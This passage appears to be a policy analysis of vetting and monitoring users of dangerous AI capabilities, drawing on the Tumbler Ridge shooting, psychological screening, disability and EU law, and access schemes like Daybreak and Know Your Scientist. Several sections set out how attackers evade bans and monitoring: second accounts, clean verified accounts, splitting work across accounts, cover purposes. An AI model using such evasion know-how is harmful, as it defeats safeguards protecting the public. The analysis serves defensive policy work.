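It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police might have visited and found no grounds to act. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how Van Rootselaar obtained the weapons, whether state systems failed and what mental health services were available in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

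Banning the account was a weak response on its own here because the danger came from guns, which OpenAI didn't control. If the danger came from the model's help, for example with making a pathogen, a ban would cut off that help unless the person could open another account or find an equally capable model elsewhere.

### What the company and the governments changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the shooting and told the company to improve its safety measures quickly or face legislation, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). In a letter dated 26 February, OpenAI said that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. It had also loosened its criteria so reviewers can refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Some of this work had begun months before. OpenAI conceded that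 under the newer rules it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In March it agreed to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in its reviews of high-risk Canadian cases, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the previous year. It wasn't clear at the time whether OpenAI had agreed. In April, Solomon said Canada's AI Safety Institute had obtained all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute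 looking at OpenAI protocols*.

The federal government has since proposed the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which would cover chatbots as well as social media. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This duty depends on what the user has expressed, so companies wouldn't have to infer anyone's personality, but they would need software that checks every conversation for such statements.

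The bill wouldn't require companies to report threats to the police, but they would have to disclose their criteria for reporting, "if any", and how many reports they made. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the police. People could tell from the number of reports whether companies had become more cautious, but they would have to follow up each case to learn whether companies were reporting the right people. As of early December 2026, the bill was still in committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected amendments in the new year.

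British Columbia is also suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

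### Innocent conversations that look alarming

Novelists write about murders, historians ask how massacres happened, and people who have survived violence may describe it in detail. Someone furious with an abusive former partner may say things to a chatbot that they would never act on. OpenAI acknowledges all this and relies on its reviewers to consider the context.

Context is harder to judge for users of dangerous capabilities. A security researcher's job may be to think like an intruder, and a biosecurity team may spend weeks writing out how an attack could unfold. Their chats could look worse than those of a careful attacker, who would ask dull technical questions and never mention a motive. A reviewer could ask the researcher's institution whether the project exists, which would probably settle more cases than studying the researcher's tone further. A novelist may have nobody who can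 confirm the project, and an attacker can falsely claim to be writing a novel.

### Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

If users learn that an alarming confession could end their access or bring the police, some will keep quiet. Indirect evidence for this comes from *It's only a computer* (2014), in which Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer ran it and others that a human controlled it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. A chatbot loses some of that advantage if a human may review its conversations.

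Surveillance may affect what people are willing to look up. Penney (2016) found in *Chilling Effects* that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell immediately after June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by the US government. The study did not involve modern chatbots, so the size of the effect on chatbot users is unknown.

Losing this candour could do harm. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats with ChatGPT. If even a small share of them stopped mentioning it, the chatbot would have no reason to point them to help. OpenAI seems to have considered this when it chose in 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police, a policy described in CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The company has also argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according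 to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. The argument is reasonable, even though it turned out badly in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Approved users of a dangerous capability would have a stronger reason to hide their problems, because their work might depend on keeping access. They would be in a similar position to pilots who conceal depression to protect their careers. A scientist who might otherwise have told a chatbot about a breakdown would say nothing, and the company would lose the information it had hoped to use.

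### Attackers can keep their accounts clean

Van Rootselaar evaded a ban with a second account, even though OpenAI was supposed to be looking for returning users. Verifying each person's identity would make this harder, and access programmes for dangerous capabilities can require it. But someone who had planned for months would probably think to use the verified account only for work, and discuss violent ideas with another company's chatbot or an open-weight model on a laptop.

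Monitoring should therefore work best on people who are impulsive, in crisis, or unaware that anyone might read their messages. Those people are worth finding, as Tumbler Ridge shows. But an absence of alarming messages is very weak evidence that someone is safe.

### Can a company ignore what it already holds?

The best reply to these objections is that the company already has the conversations. An employer who decides against personality tests never sees the results, but OpenAI's staff had read what Van Rootselaar wrote. After the shooting, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. Bond counts more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Florida is also criminally investigating OpenAI over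 a university shooting in which the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

This is a strong argument for acting on an explicit threat once somebody has seen it, but a much weaker one for scoring every user's personality, because a personality score doesn't exist until the company creates it. Creating one could even expose the company to more blame. If it labeled a million users "high risk" and one of them later killed someone, the label would look like an ignored warning, even if it had been almost meaningless.

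Fear of blame could also push companies to report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, a critical commentary, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would encourage companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This argument is weaker because the bill contains no duty to report, though a company that had just seen OpenAI's troubles might over-report anyway. Sharon Polsky, a Canadian privacy advocate quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, asks more broadly how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

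If an approved user writes about wanting to poison people, a company that controls a dangerous capability can pause their access, as the nuclear programme does, while a person reads the exchange in context and contacts the user or their institution. A reasonable doubt is enough to justify the pause, since a toxicologist who was joking would lose only a few days' work. The company can then call the police if the threat looks real.

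## Whom would screening wrongly exclude, and would it be lawful?

A psychological screen would refuse far more harmless applicants than attackers. It would disproportionately exclude people with a psychiatric history and people whose language, culture or way of thinking the tests don't suit. Surveys of pilots suggest that many applicants would hide their problems or avoid treatment to keep their access. American and European law allow some screening but make it hard to refuse someone solely because of a diagnosis or personality score.

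### Harmless people who could fail

Someone who has recovered from a mental illness still has a record of it. US gun law shows how many people a rule based on such records can cover. *Firearm Disqualification and Rights Restoration Among Adults with Mental Illness in Virginia* (Swanson, Easter and colleagues, 2025) studied 128,090 adults with a serious mental illness and at least one psychiatric hospital stay. Among those whose gun ban rested only on a mental health record, police arrested about 57 in 100,000 a year for a violent gun crime before the ban and 37 during it. Arrests for other violent crimes didn't fall, so the ban itself probably caused some of the drop. But at those rates, the state had to ban about 5,000 people for a year to prevent one such arrest.

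Questionnaires can misjudge people who have never been ill. Judge Terence Evans (2005), in *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center*, quoted several statements from an older edition of the MMPI personality inventory. One was "My soul sometimes leaves my body", which some people might believe as part of their religion. Another described a habit of counting unimportant things, such as the bulbs in electric signs, which an autistic person might truthfully report while being no danger to anyone.

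An interview poses other risks for autistic applicants. Someone who avoids eye contact, speaks in a flat voice and talks at length about viruses could strike an examiner as cold or obsessed. Lack of empathy counts towards a psychopathy rating, and an assessor may mistake not showing a feeling for not having it. Some laws already treat disability itself as a warning sign. In their earlier review of gun policy, Swanson and colleagues note that Illinois requires clinicians to report people with a developmental or intellectual disability, who may include some autistic people, to its gun licensing system.

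Language and culture can also shift a whole group's scores. Suppose a developer sets its threshold so that the test flags 10% of harmless people in the country where psychologists developed it. Harmless people who take it in a second language might score half a standard deviation higher, because they misread some items or describe distress differently. If scores follow a normal distribution, the test would flag about 22% of them. A developer with users worldwide would have to check for such shifts in each language, and would probably have too few applicants in many languages to do so.

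Character screening leaves more to the screener's own opinion. In 1919, North Carolina let county sheriffs refuse a pistol permit to anyone they thought lacked "good moral character". Swanson (2020) argues in *The color of risk protection orders* that such a law would plainly have worked against Black people in the segregated South. A developer that relied on references and a general impression of trustworthiness could favour people who resemble its own staff, even without intending to.

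### Racial differences in the records

If a developer checked applicants' psychiatric and criminal records, the racial differences in those records would also affect its decisions. The Virginia figures help show where these differences arise. Black people made up 29% of the patients but about a fifth of Virginia's population. (The study gives 13.6% for the state, which appears to be the national figure.) The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the share of each group with a reported gun ban.

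| Basis of the reported ban | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health record only | 31.5% | 30.0% |
| Criminal record only | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| Both | 10.4% | 12.3% |

In this group, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a disqualifying criminal record (28% against 23%), but the mental health ban covered about 42% of each. Much of the racial difference in mental health bans therefore came from who entered the group. Poverty may be part of the reason, because the study drew on state hospitals and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

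*Racial and Ethnic Inequities in Inpatient Psychiatric Civil Commitment* (Shea, Dotson and colleagues, 2022) found that Black patients had 1.57 times the odds of white patients of being admitted involuntarily, after adjusting for other differences between them. For patients who were multiracial or of another race, the odds were 2.12 times those of white patients. But according to *Disparities in Mental Health Care*, a 2026 bibliography for trainee psychiatrists, the same study found no significant racial difference in whether the hospital petitioned for commitment or the case went to court. The distinction between admission and commitment matters because the federal gun ban depends on formal commitment. The study covered a single site, so other hospitals may differ.

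In one year, health workers in Boston made nearly 500 requests for an ambulance and police to bring someone in for a compulsory evaluation. GBH's *Black Bostonians are more likely to be sent for involuntary mental health* (2024) reports that more than 40% of the requests concerned Black patients, although Black people are less than a quarter of residents. In about three-quarters of cases, the person making the request hadn't directly evaluated the patient.

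These gaps don't prove that clinicians are biased. The Treatment Advocacy Center (2024), which supports compulsory treatment for some people with severe mental illness, points out that Black patients often get effective care later and may therefore be sicker when they reach hospital. But the bibliography describes a study in which Black patients were more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, although population surveys find it equally common in both groups. Both explanations could be partly true, and a developer reading an applicant's file couldn't tell which applied and would refuse the person either way.

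Relying on conduct reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Several US states let courts temporarily take guns from people who behave dangerously. In King County, Washington, Black people made up 12.0% of those subject to these orders but 6.9% of the population. In Marion County, Indiana, nonwhite people were underrepresented, at 24% of gun removals and 38% of residents. Swanson warns that even there, police might have acted on weaker evidence when the owner was nonwhite.

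### Pilots who avoid doctors

Aviation provides the best evidence of what people do when a medical problem could make them lose something they value. A pilot who mentions a new symptom at a routine examination may lose the right to fly, temporarily or permanently, as Hoffman (2023) explains in *Aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance due to fear for aeromedical certificate loss*. Pilots reported how they respond to that risk in three surveys: *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* and *Mental health of airline pilots in France*.

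| Pilots surveyed | Number | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| US pilots of all kinds | 3,765 | 56% had avoided healthcare for fear of losing their flying status |
| US military pilots | About 260 | 72% had avoided healthcare, 42.5% had withheld information at a medical screening, and 33.7% had flown with a new symptom they thought needed checking |
| French airline pilots | 1,220 | 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate |

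The American percentages are easy to overinterpret because they cover every kind of healthcare and would include a pilot who put off seeing someone about a sore knee. The large US survey also relied on volunteers, who may have had more complaints about the system than other pilots. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from ALPA, the main American pilots' union, notes that the survey mixed airline pilots with military, corporate and private ones. The French survey is smaller, but it asked directly about psychological symptoms and covered only airline pilots. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, finds that pilots have major depression about as often as other people but seldom disclose it.

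Gun laws may have a similar effect on patients. New York's SAFE Act of 2013 requires doctors, psychologists, registered nurses and licensed clinical social workers, wherever they work, to report patients who seem likely to harm themselves or others, so that the authorities can take away their guns, according to Broome County's website. Clinicians reported more than 85,000 people between 2013 and 2016, according to WNYC's *Advocates Warn Against New York Linking Gun Violence and Mental Illness*, which also describes the case of a retired officer who had sought treatment for insomnia.

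Charder and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of New York's SAFE Act*, asked 228 patients at two mental health centres how the law would affect them. Patients said the law's provisions made them 9% less likely to seek treatment and 23% less willing to report symptoms. The survey recorded what patients expected to do, and it couldn't include people who had already stayed away from treatment.

In October 2013, Connecticut extended its gun ban to people who had entered a psychiatric hospital voluntarily, which might have led some people to avoid care. *Psychiatric Hospitalizations Before and After Firearm Reform in Connecticut* reports that inpatient stays had been roughly flat and then fell by about 2% a year. But growth in psychiatric visits to emergency departments increased from 3% to 8% a year, and one might expect those visits to fall too if people were avoiding care. A shortage of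 hospital beds could explain the drop in stays, and the study had no comparison state, so it neither confirms nor rules out an effect of the law.

### How avoidance makes a screen less safe

Concealment lowers a test's sensitivity. Suppose a test would catch 70% of people with a serious problem if they all answered honestly. If 42.5% of them withheld information, the same share as the military pilots who reported doing so, and the test missed everyone who did, it would catch only about 40%. The people it caught would tend to be the honest ones, who are probably easier to help and supervise.

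People who avoid treatment may also become more dangerous. The earlier review by Swanson and colleagues compares studies of violence among psychiatric patients. On average, 8% of outpatients in treatment had been violent, compared with 37% of people in a first episode of psychosis before they reached treatment. The two groups differ in many ways besides treatment, but the review also cites evidence that antipsychotic medication reduces violence in some patients.

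A screen could easily keep more people from mental health care than the number of attackers it stops. In the earlier worked example, the test stopped 7 attackers among 100,000 applicants. If, for illustration, 10,000 of those applicants would have sought mental health care during the year, and fear of losing access deterred 9% of them, the screen would leave 900 people without care. Nearly all of them would harm nobody else, but some would suffer badly, and a few might make a reckless mistake with a powerful tool because they went untreated.

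More people may report symptoms if the consequences are milder. In the French survey, 54% of pilots said they would report psychological symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so wouldn't affect their careers. *Determining the Causes of Mental Health Issues in Airline Pilots*, a study of 277 people, recommends giving pilots psychiatric treatment that doesn't put their licence at risk. An AI developer couldn't promise that symptoms would never affect access, but it could promise never to hold seeking treatment against a user.

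### What US disability law allows

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars many businesses that serve the public from using eligibility rules that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless the rules are necessary for the service provided. A developer would be using such a rule if it refused everyone with bipolar disorder, and perhaps also if it used a questionnaire that people with depression failed more often than others.

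A business may still exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to other people's health or safety that the business can't remove by changing its practices. Federal regulations require an individual assessment based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The business must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how long the risk would last, and whether reasonable changes would reduce it. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), about a dentist who refused to treat a patient with HIV in his office, the Supreme Court held that a sincere belief in the danger isn't enough to justify a refusal.

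A test result alone would probably not meet that standard. In the worked example, a flagged applicant had a 0.07% chance of being an attacker. Few people would call that chance significant if the possible harm were a stolen laptop, but a court might accept a much smaller probability when the possible harm is a pandemic. The court would probably also ask whether the developer could manage the risk by logging the person's use, requiring a second approver or offering a weaker model.

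It's unclear whether Title III covers an AI model sold online, because federal courts disagree about whether it covers businesses with no physical premises for customers. In 2012 a court in Massachusetts held that the law could apply to Netflix's streaming service. In 2015 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that it did not apply, because the service had no connection to a physical place. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, but their customers could sue in other parts of the country.

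Employers face stricter rules on the tests themselves. *Karraker* concerned three brothers who worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. To be promoted, they had to take a set of tests that included 502 MMPI questions. Anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the whole set could not be promoted.

Rent-A-Center argued that it used the MMPI only to measure personality and mood, and that someone might score high on depression after losing their keys that morning. Evans asked why a company would reject a future manager over lost keys, and reasoned that the test either was a poor predictor or measured something deeper than a passing mood. The court classed the test as a medical examination, which the ADA forbids before a job offer, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and could keep people with a mental illness from being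 promoted. The court thought it didn't matter that no psychologist had interpreted the scores.

The court didn't decide whether the test was job-related and necessary for the business, because the company never made that argument. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between this court and another federal appeals court over such tests. According to *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006), the ADA also lets an employer require a medical examination after making a job offer, as long as it examines all new employees and keeps the results confidential. For current staff, an examination has to be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

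*Karraker* doesn't directly protect a customer applying for an AI model. But a developer might ask a university to test its own researchers before giving them access, and the university would have to follow the employment rules. The university would have more freedom if the test weren't medical. In its guidance, the federal employment regulator considers a test non-medical if it is designed and used only to show whether someone is likely to lie. An exam on laboratory safety would presumably be fine too, but neither test would reveal much about a well-prepared attacker.

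### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use such data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to sensitive facts someone could infer from other data. A developer that estimated a user's risk of psychosis from chats would therefore probably be handling health data, even if it never saw a medical record.

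Consent may not make screening lawful, because it has to be freely given. An applicant who must agree to a psychological test or lose access to a tool they need for work has little real choice. A law could authorise screening in the public interest, with safeguards, but a developer couldn't give itself that authority. The GDPR also limits private companies' use of criminal records, so a developer couldn't simply check those instead.

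A separate rule restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, and the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the rule by buying risk scores from a contractor and having an employee approve them without further review.

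The EU's AI Act adds two bans that have applied since February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A model that rated applicants' personalities to find future bioterrorists seems very close to what the ban describes. Software that helped staff investigate an actual attempt to design a weapon would be much less likely to violate it.

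It is less clear whether the first ban applies to AI developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, it applies mainly to police and to companies that act for them or have a legal duty to assess the risk of crime. It doesn't cover companies that profile customers in the ordinary course of business and predict crime only incidentally. A developer could claim that exclusion, but predicting crime would be the whole purpose of a screen meant to find attackers. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

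The second ban, on social scoring, clearly applies to private companies. It covers AI systems that score people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban could well cover refusing someone a biology model because of their chats about a divorce, but it would not cover suspending an account because its owner had repeatedly tried to misuse that model. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would mainly have delayed and simplified the rules for high-risk systems, and would have left both bans in place.

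The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so these bans wouldn't stop a human psychologist from interviewing applicants. The GDPR would still apply to the psychologist's notes.

### Is losing an AI capability like losing a job?

Supporters of screening can fairly say that this comparison exaggerates the harm, because most people never need to engineer a virus or break into a network. A refused applicant can still use the general model, keep their job and drive. Private companies already turn customers away for many reasons, and people who accept false alarms at airport security might accept some in this screening too.

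This argument is persuasive for a hobbyist curious about pathogens, but much less so for a virologist or security engineer whose work depends on the restricted capability. A scientist shut out of a model that beats experts at some biological tasks may lose grants and discoveries to colleagues who can use it. If an employer builds its work around the model, it may have nothing left for the scientist to do, and the scientist would then lose a job because of the developer's refusal.

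The harm also grows if developers share results. Someone whom one company refuses by mistake can try another, but if companies shared a list of "unfit" users, the others would refuse that person too. If an employer learned that one member of a team had failed a psychological screen, colleagues might suspect a mental illness that the person didn't have or had chosen to keep private.

Under the GDPR, losing the main tool of one's profession could count as a "similarly significant" effect, though losing access to a novelty is unlikely to. As more research and security work comes to depend on restricted models, it will be harder to argue that refusal is a minor inconvenience.

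### Assessment, reasons, appeal and expiry

Courts and regulators don't all ask for the same protections, but four come up repeatedly. One is individual assessment, which would rule out refusing people for a diagnosis alone. It should also mean that the decision-maker has looked at the person's own case. The Boston requests show how easily professionals can skip that step.

Supporters and opponents of strict gun laws agree on much of this. Swanson and Rosenberg (2023), in *American Gun Violence & Mental Illness*, repeat the earlier review's call for rules based on behaviour. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *Part III*, also supports restricting specific individuals whose actions show a heightened risk, with due process and a way to restore their rights.

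Giving reasons is harder for a developer, because an attacker could learn from a detailed explanation how to pass next time. But the developer could name the fact that led to the refusal without publishing the whole scoring method. An applicant refused because of a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name could then correct the mistake, much as rejected laboratory workers could in the US pathogen programme.

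An appeal helps only people who can use it. Among people whose guns were taken in Indiana, 63% of nonwhite owners and 51% of white owners missed the hearing where they could have recovered them, and lost them by default. UC Davis Health's *New study finds racial and ethnic differences in perception and use* (2022) reports that Black people facing similar gun-removal orders in California were the least likely to have a lawyer. A developer could make appeals free, accept them in writing and in several languages, and assign them to a reviewer who wasn't involved in the first decision.

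The fourth protection is an end date. California's gun ban after a short emergency hospital stay lasts five years, but many American bans that follow a commitment have no time limit. *Mental Health History Is History* (2022), a law review article, argues that a lifetime ban based on a past commitment is unconstitutional. In Virginia, people can ask a court to restore their gun rights. Only 261 people in the study succeeded, while about 70,000 others had a reported ban, though many of them may never have applied.

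Outcomes were mixed for the 261 people after they regained their rights. Police had arrested 40% of them for a violent offence beforehand and 15% afterwards, but the monthly rate was about the same because the researchers had followed them for nearly three times as long before the change as after it. Arrests involving a gun became much rarer, with only four people arrested for such offences afterwards. But 30% later had a new mental health disqualification, and 23% had a criminal one. A developer could therefore let refusals expire after a fixed period, but begin with supervised access and monitor the returning user.

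## How do identity, purpose and conduct checks compare?

Like psychological screening, checks on identity, purpose and conduct can't reveal a hidden motive. But users can correct errors in these checks more easily than a mistaken judgement of their character. The checks also work better together, because verifying identity makes a ban harder to evade and a stated purpose gives reviewers something to compare a user's requests with. Only monitoring conduct has much chance of catching someone whose credentials and job are genuine. None of the checks helps when an attacker can do the work with tools that don't require approval.

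### What OpenAI checks and what approval unlocks

OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity adds two levels, Blue and Red, to ordinary access. The table gives the rules as of November 2026. Its last column, taken from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), shows how often models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

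| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | 2.0% |
| Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, for work such as authorised break-in tests | 95.0% |

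To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI then reviews the application and may refuse it. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. Red requires stronger verification, and even Red customers need separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. The extra capabilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects.

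In OpenAI's test, passing the checks for Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. An attacker with a real passport and a security key would therefore gain little of this kind of help, and most of the protection depends on how well OpenAI chooses organisations for Red. The test didn't cover other work that Blue unlocks and that could help an intruder, such as finding flaws in software.

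The completion rates also don't show whether OpenAI approves the right people. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many approved users later misused their access and how many legitimate applicants OpenAI turned away. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives neither number. The application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and combines them with its other safeguards.

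For biology, OpenAI makes the customer do more of the work. Besides proving its identity and purpose, an organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, divide sensitive duties between staff, and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over misuse of its credentials. These terms give a laboratory a good reason to supervise its researchers. But they may tempt it to keep quiet about a doubtful case, since one report could end the whole laboratory's access.

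### Anthropic's and Google's restrictions

Anthropic asks some users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. Verification usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges or student cards, so the check establishes who someone is but not where they work. The application process for Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, has to cover employment separately.

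Anthropic lists several reasons for banning a user, including repeated violations of its usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported country. A banned user can log in to the blocked account and submit an appeal, which a safety team can investigate. At least as written, this is better for the user than OpenAI's "sole discretion".

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts relies on keeping the number of users small. A small group is easier to check and supervise, but it excludes many professional network defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

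All three companies can cut off a user immediately as long as people reach the model through the company's service and don't have their own copy.

### The three tiers of Know Your Scientist

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make the most detailed proposal for checking biologists. It covers specialised tools that design proteins or predict their structure. Software can't reliably detect whether a newly designed protein would be dangerous, so they argue that a provider should also consider whether it trusts the designer.

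Tier I makes research institutions responsible for vetting. A scientist applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the project. The provider decides which institutions to trust, perhaps by checking whether they have a biosafety committee, and sets a higher standard for riskier tools. It also refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist groups and restricted organisations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These refusals rely on records of identity and past conduct, so the provider doesn't have to judge the applicant's character itself.

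Tier II screens what the tool produces. Software compares each new sequence with those of known pathogens and looks for hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the user's declared project doesn't explain, the provider can freeze the output until a person reviews it. In Feldman and colleagues' example, a scientist developing an influenza vaccine could legitimately generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but the same sequences would be suspicious from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes.

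Tier III checks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs or work that drifts from the stated purpose. When warning signs reach a threshold, a human reviewer decides whether to suspend the user. No single event triggers a penalty. An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tool could lose access for all its users.

The first two tiers have fairly clear weaknesses. Comparing sequences with known pathogens misses new designs, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also declare a purpose that covers the dangerous work, such as developing a vaccine against the pathogen they want to modify. The institution would then have to notice something wrong with the person or the project, and most universities have little experience of looking for saboteurs.

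The proposal also includes a shared list of banned users, because a ban from one tool may achieve very little if the person can switch to another. But a single company's mistake could then shut a scientist out of an entire field, so people on the list would need a way to get errors corrected everywhere at once.

### Matching the check to the risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is less prescriptive. It sorts biological tools into four levels of risk and recommends unrestricted release only for the lowest. For the other three, users have to show a legitimate reason for access, and the requirements get stricter as the risk rises.

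The framework also allows looser checks on people who use a tool hosted on the developer's servers than on people who want their own copy, because the developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

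This seems sensible, because a developer that can monitor and stop a user has less need to predict what that user will do. That is also an argument against requiring a psychological assessment for access to a hosted model. But the framework draws on interviews, case studies and an expert workshop, so it is based on informed opinion rather than a measured reduction in misuse.

A third proposal, from Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), is that an AI system should sort its possible outputs into categories and release sensitive ones only to users with the right credentials. A verified virologist might get detailed answers about viruses but not working code for an attack on a hospital network. This would limit the damage from a stolen account or a bad approval. Daybreak is a rough version of the idea, since approval for Red unlocks advanced hacking help but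 doesn't affect access to biology help. Precise categories wouldn't stop a malicious virologist, though, because their credentials would unlock the dangerous answers.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have checked customers' identities and monitored their transactions for decades, so they offer the longest record of KYC in practice, but the results aren't encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. In a 2020 paper, the researcher Ronald Pol put the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1%, and calculated that compliance cost more than a hundred times as much as authorities recovered.

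Most alerts also lead to no visible response. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and sent the authorities about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the typical bank, investigators followed up about 4% of the reports. If that share applied to all the banks, only about one alert in 600 led to a visible response. The institute lobbies for lighter rules, and investigators don't always tell a bank when a report was useful, so the true share could be higher.

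The amount of money seized also understates success, because it leaves out criminals who never tried to open an account and cases that the police solved later with a bank's records. An AI company has some advantages over a bank. It can read the request itself, while a bank that sees a payment of $9,000 has to guess what it was for. It would also have far fewer approved users to watch.

But AI companies have a harder task in one respect, because a country can live with a banking system that misses most dirty money, while missing a single attacker with a pathogen could be a disaster. Feldman and colleagues point out that payments still flow around the world despite banks' checks. This is good evidence that people will tolerate KYC, but it doesn't show that KYC stops many criminals. Banks' experience supports identity checks mainly as a way to exclude known offenders and trace people afterwards.

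### Why monitoring needs identity and purpose

Monitoring is much more useful when a company knows who its users are. An anonymous attacker can divide a suspicious project among ten accounts so that none of them looks alarming, and open an eleventh if the company bans one. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account shows how easily someone can escape a ban when the company hasn't tied accounts to verified people. Feldman and colleagues also argue that verifying identity without monitoring can't detect gradual misuse.

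Waiting for several alerts before reviewing a user can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary scientist triggers an alert in 2% of weeks and someone misusing the tool does so in 20% of weeks. If one alert in a year led to a review, the company would review about 65% of ordinary scientists. If a review required five alerts in a year, the company would review about 0.4% of them and still catch about 99% of the people who misused the tool all year.

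Real monitoring would do worse than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that alerts occur independently, but an influenza researcher may trigger one every week for the same innocent reason. Recording each user's approved purpose lets reviewers ignore alerts that the project explains. The calculation also assumes a year of misuse, but an attacker who needs only three weeks would probably finish before the fifth alert. A company should therefore respond immediately to an unmistakably harmful request, such as one for help spreading a pathogen, and apply the alert threshold only to ambiguous ones.

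Conduct checks should catch reckless users more easily than deliberate attackers. A security researcher who keeps running tests on networks outside the agreed scope leaves a record and may not try to hide it. Repeated minor breaches may also predict later trouble, as they did among German drivers. When the company suspends someone, it can at least point to specific actions, and the user can respond to them.

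### Stolen and borrowed accounts

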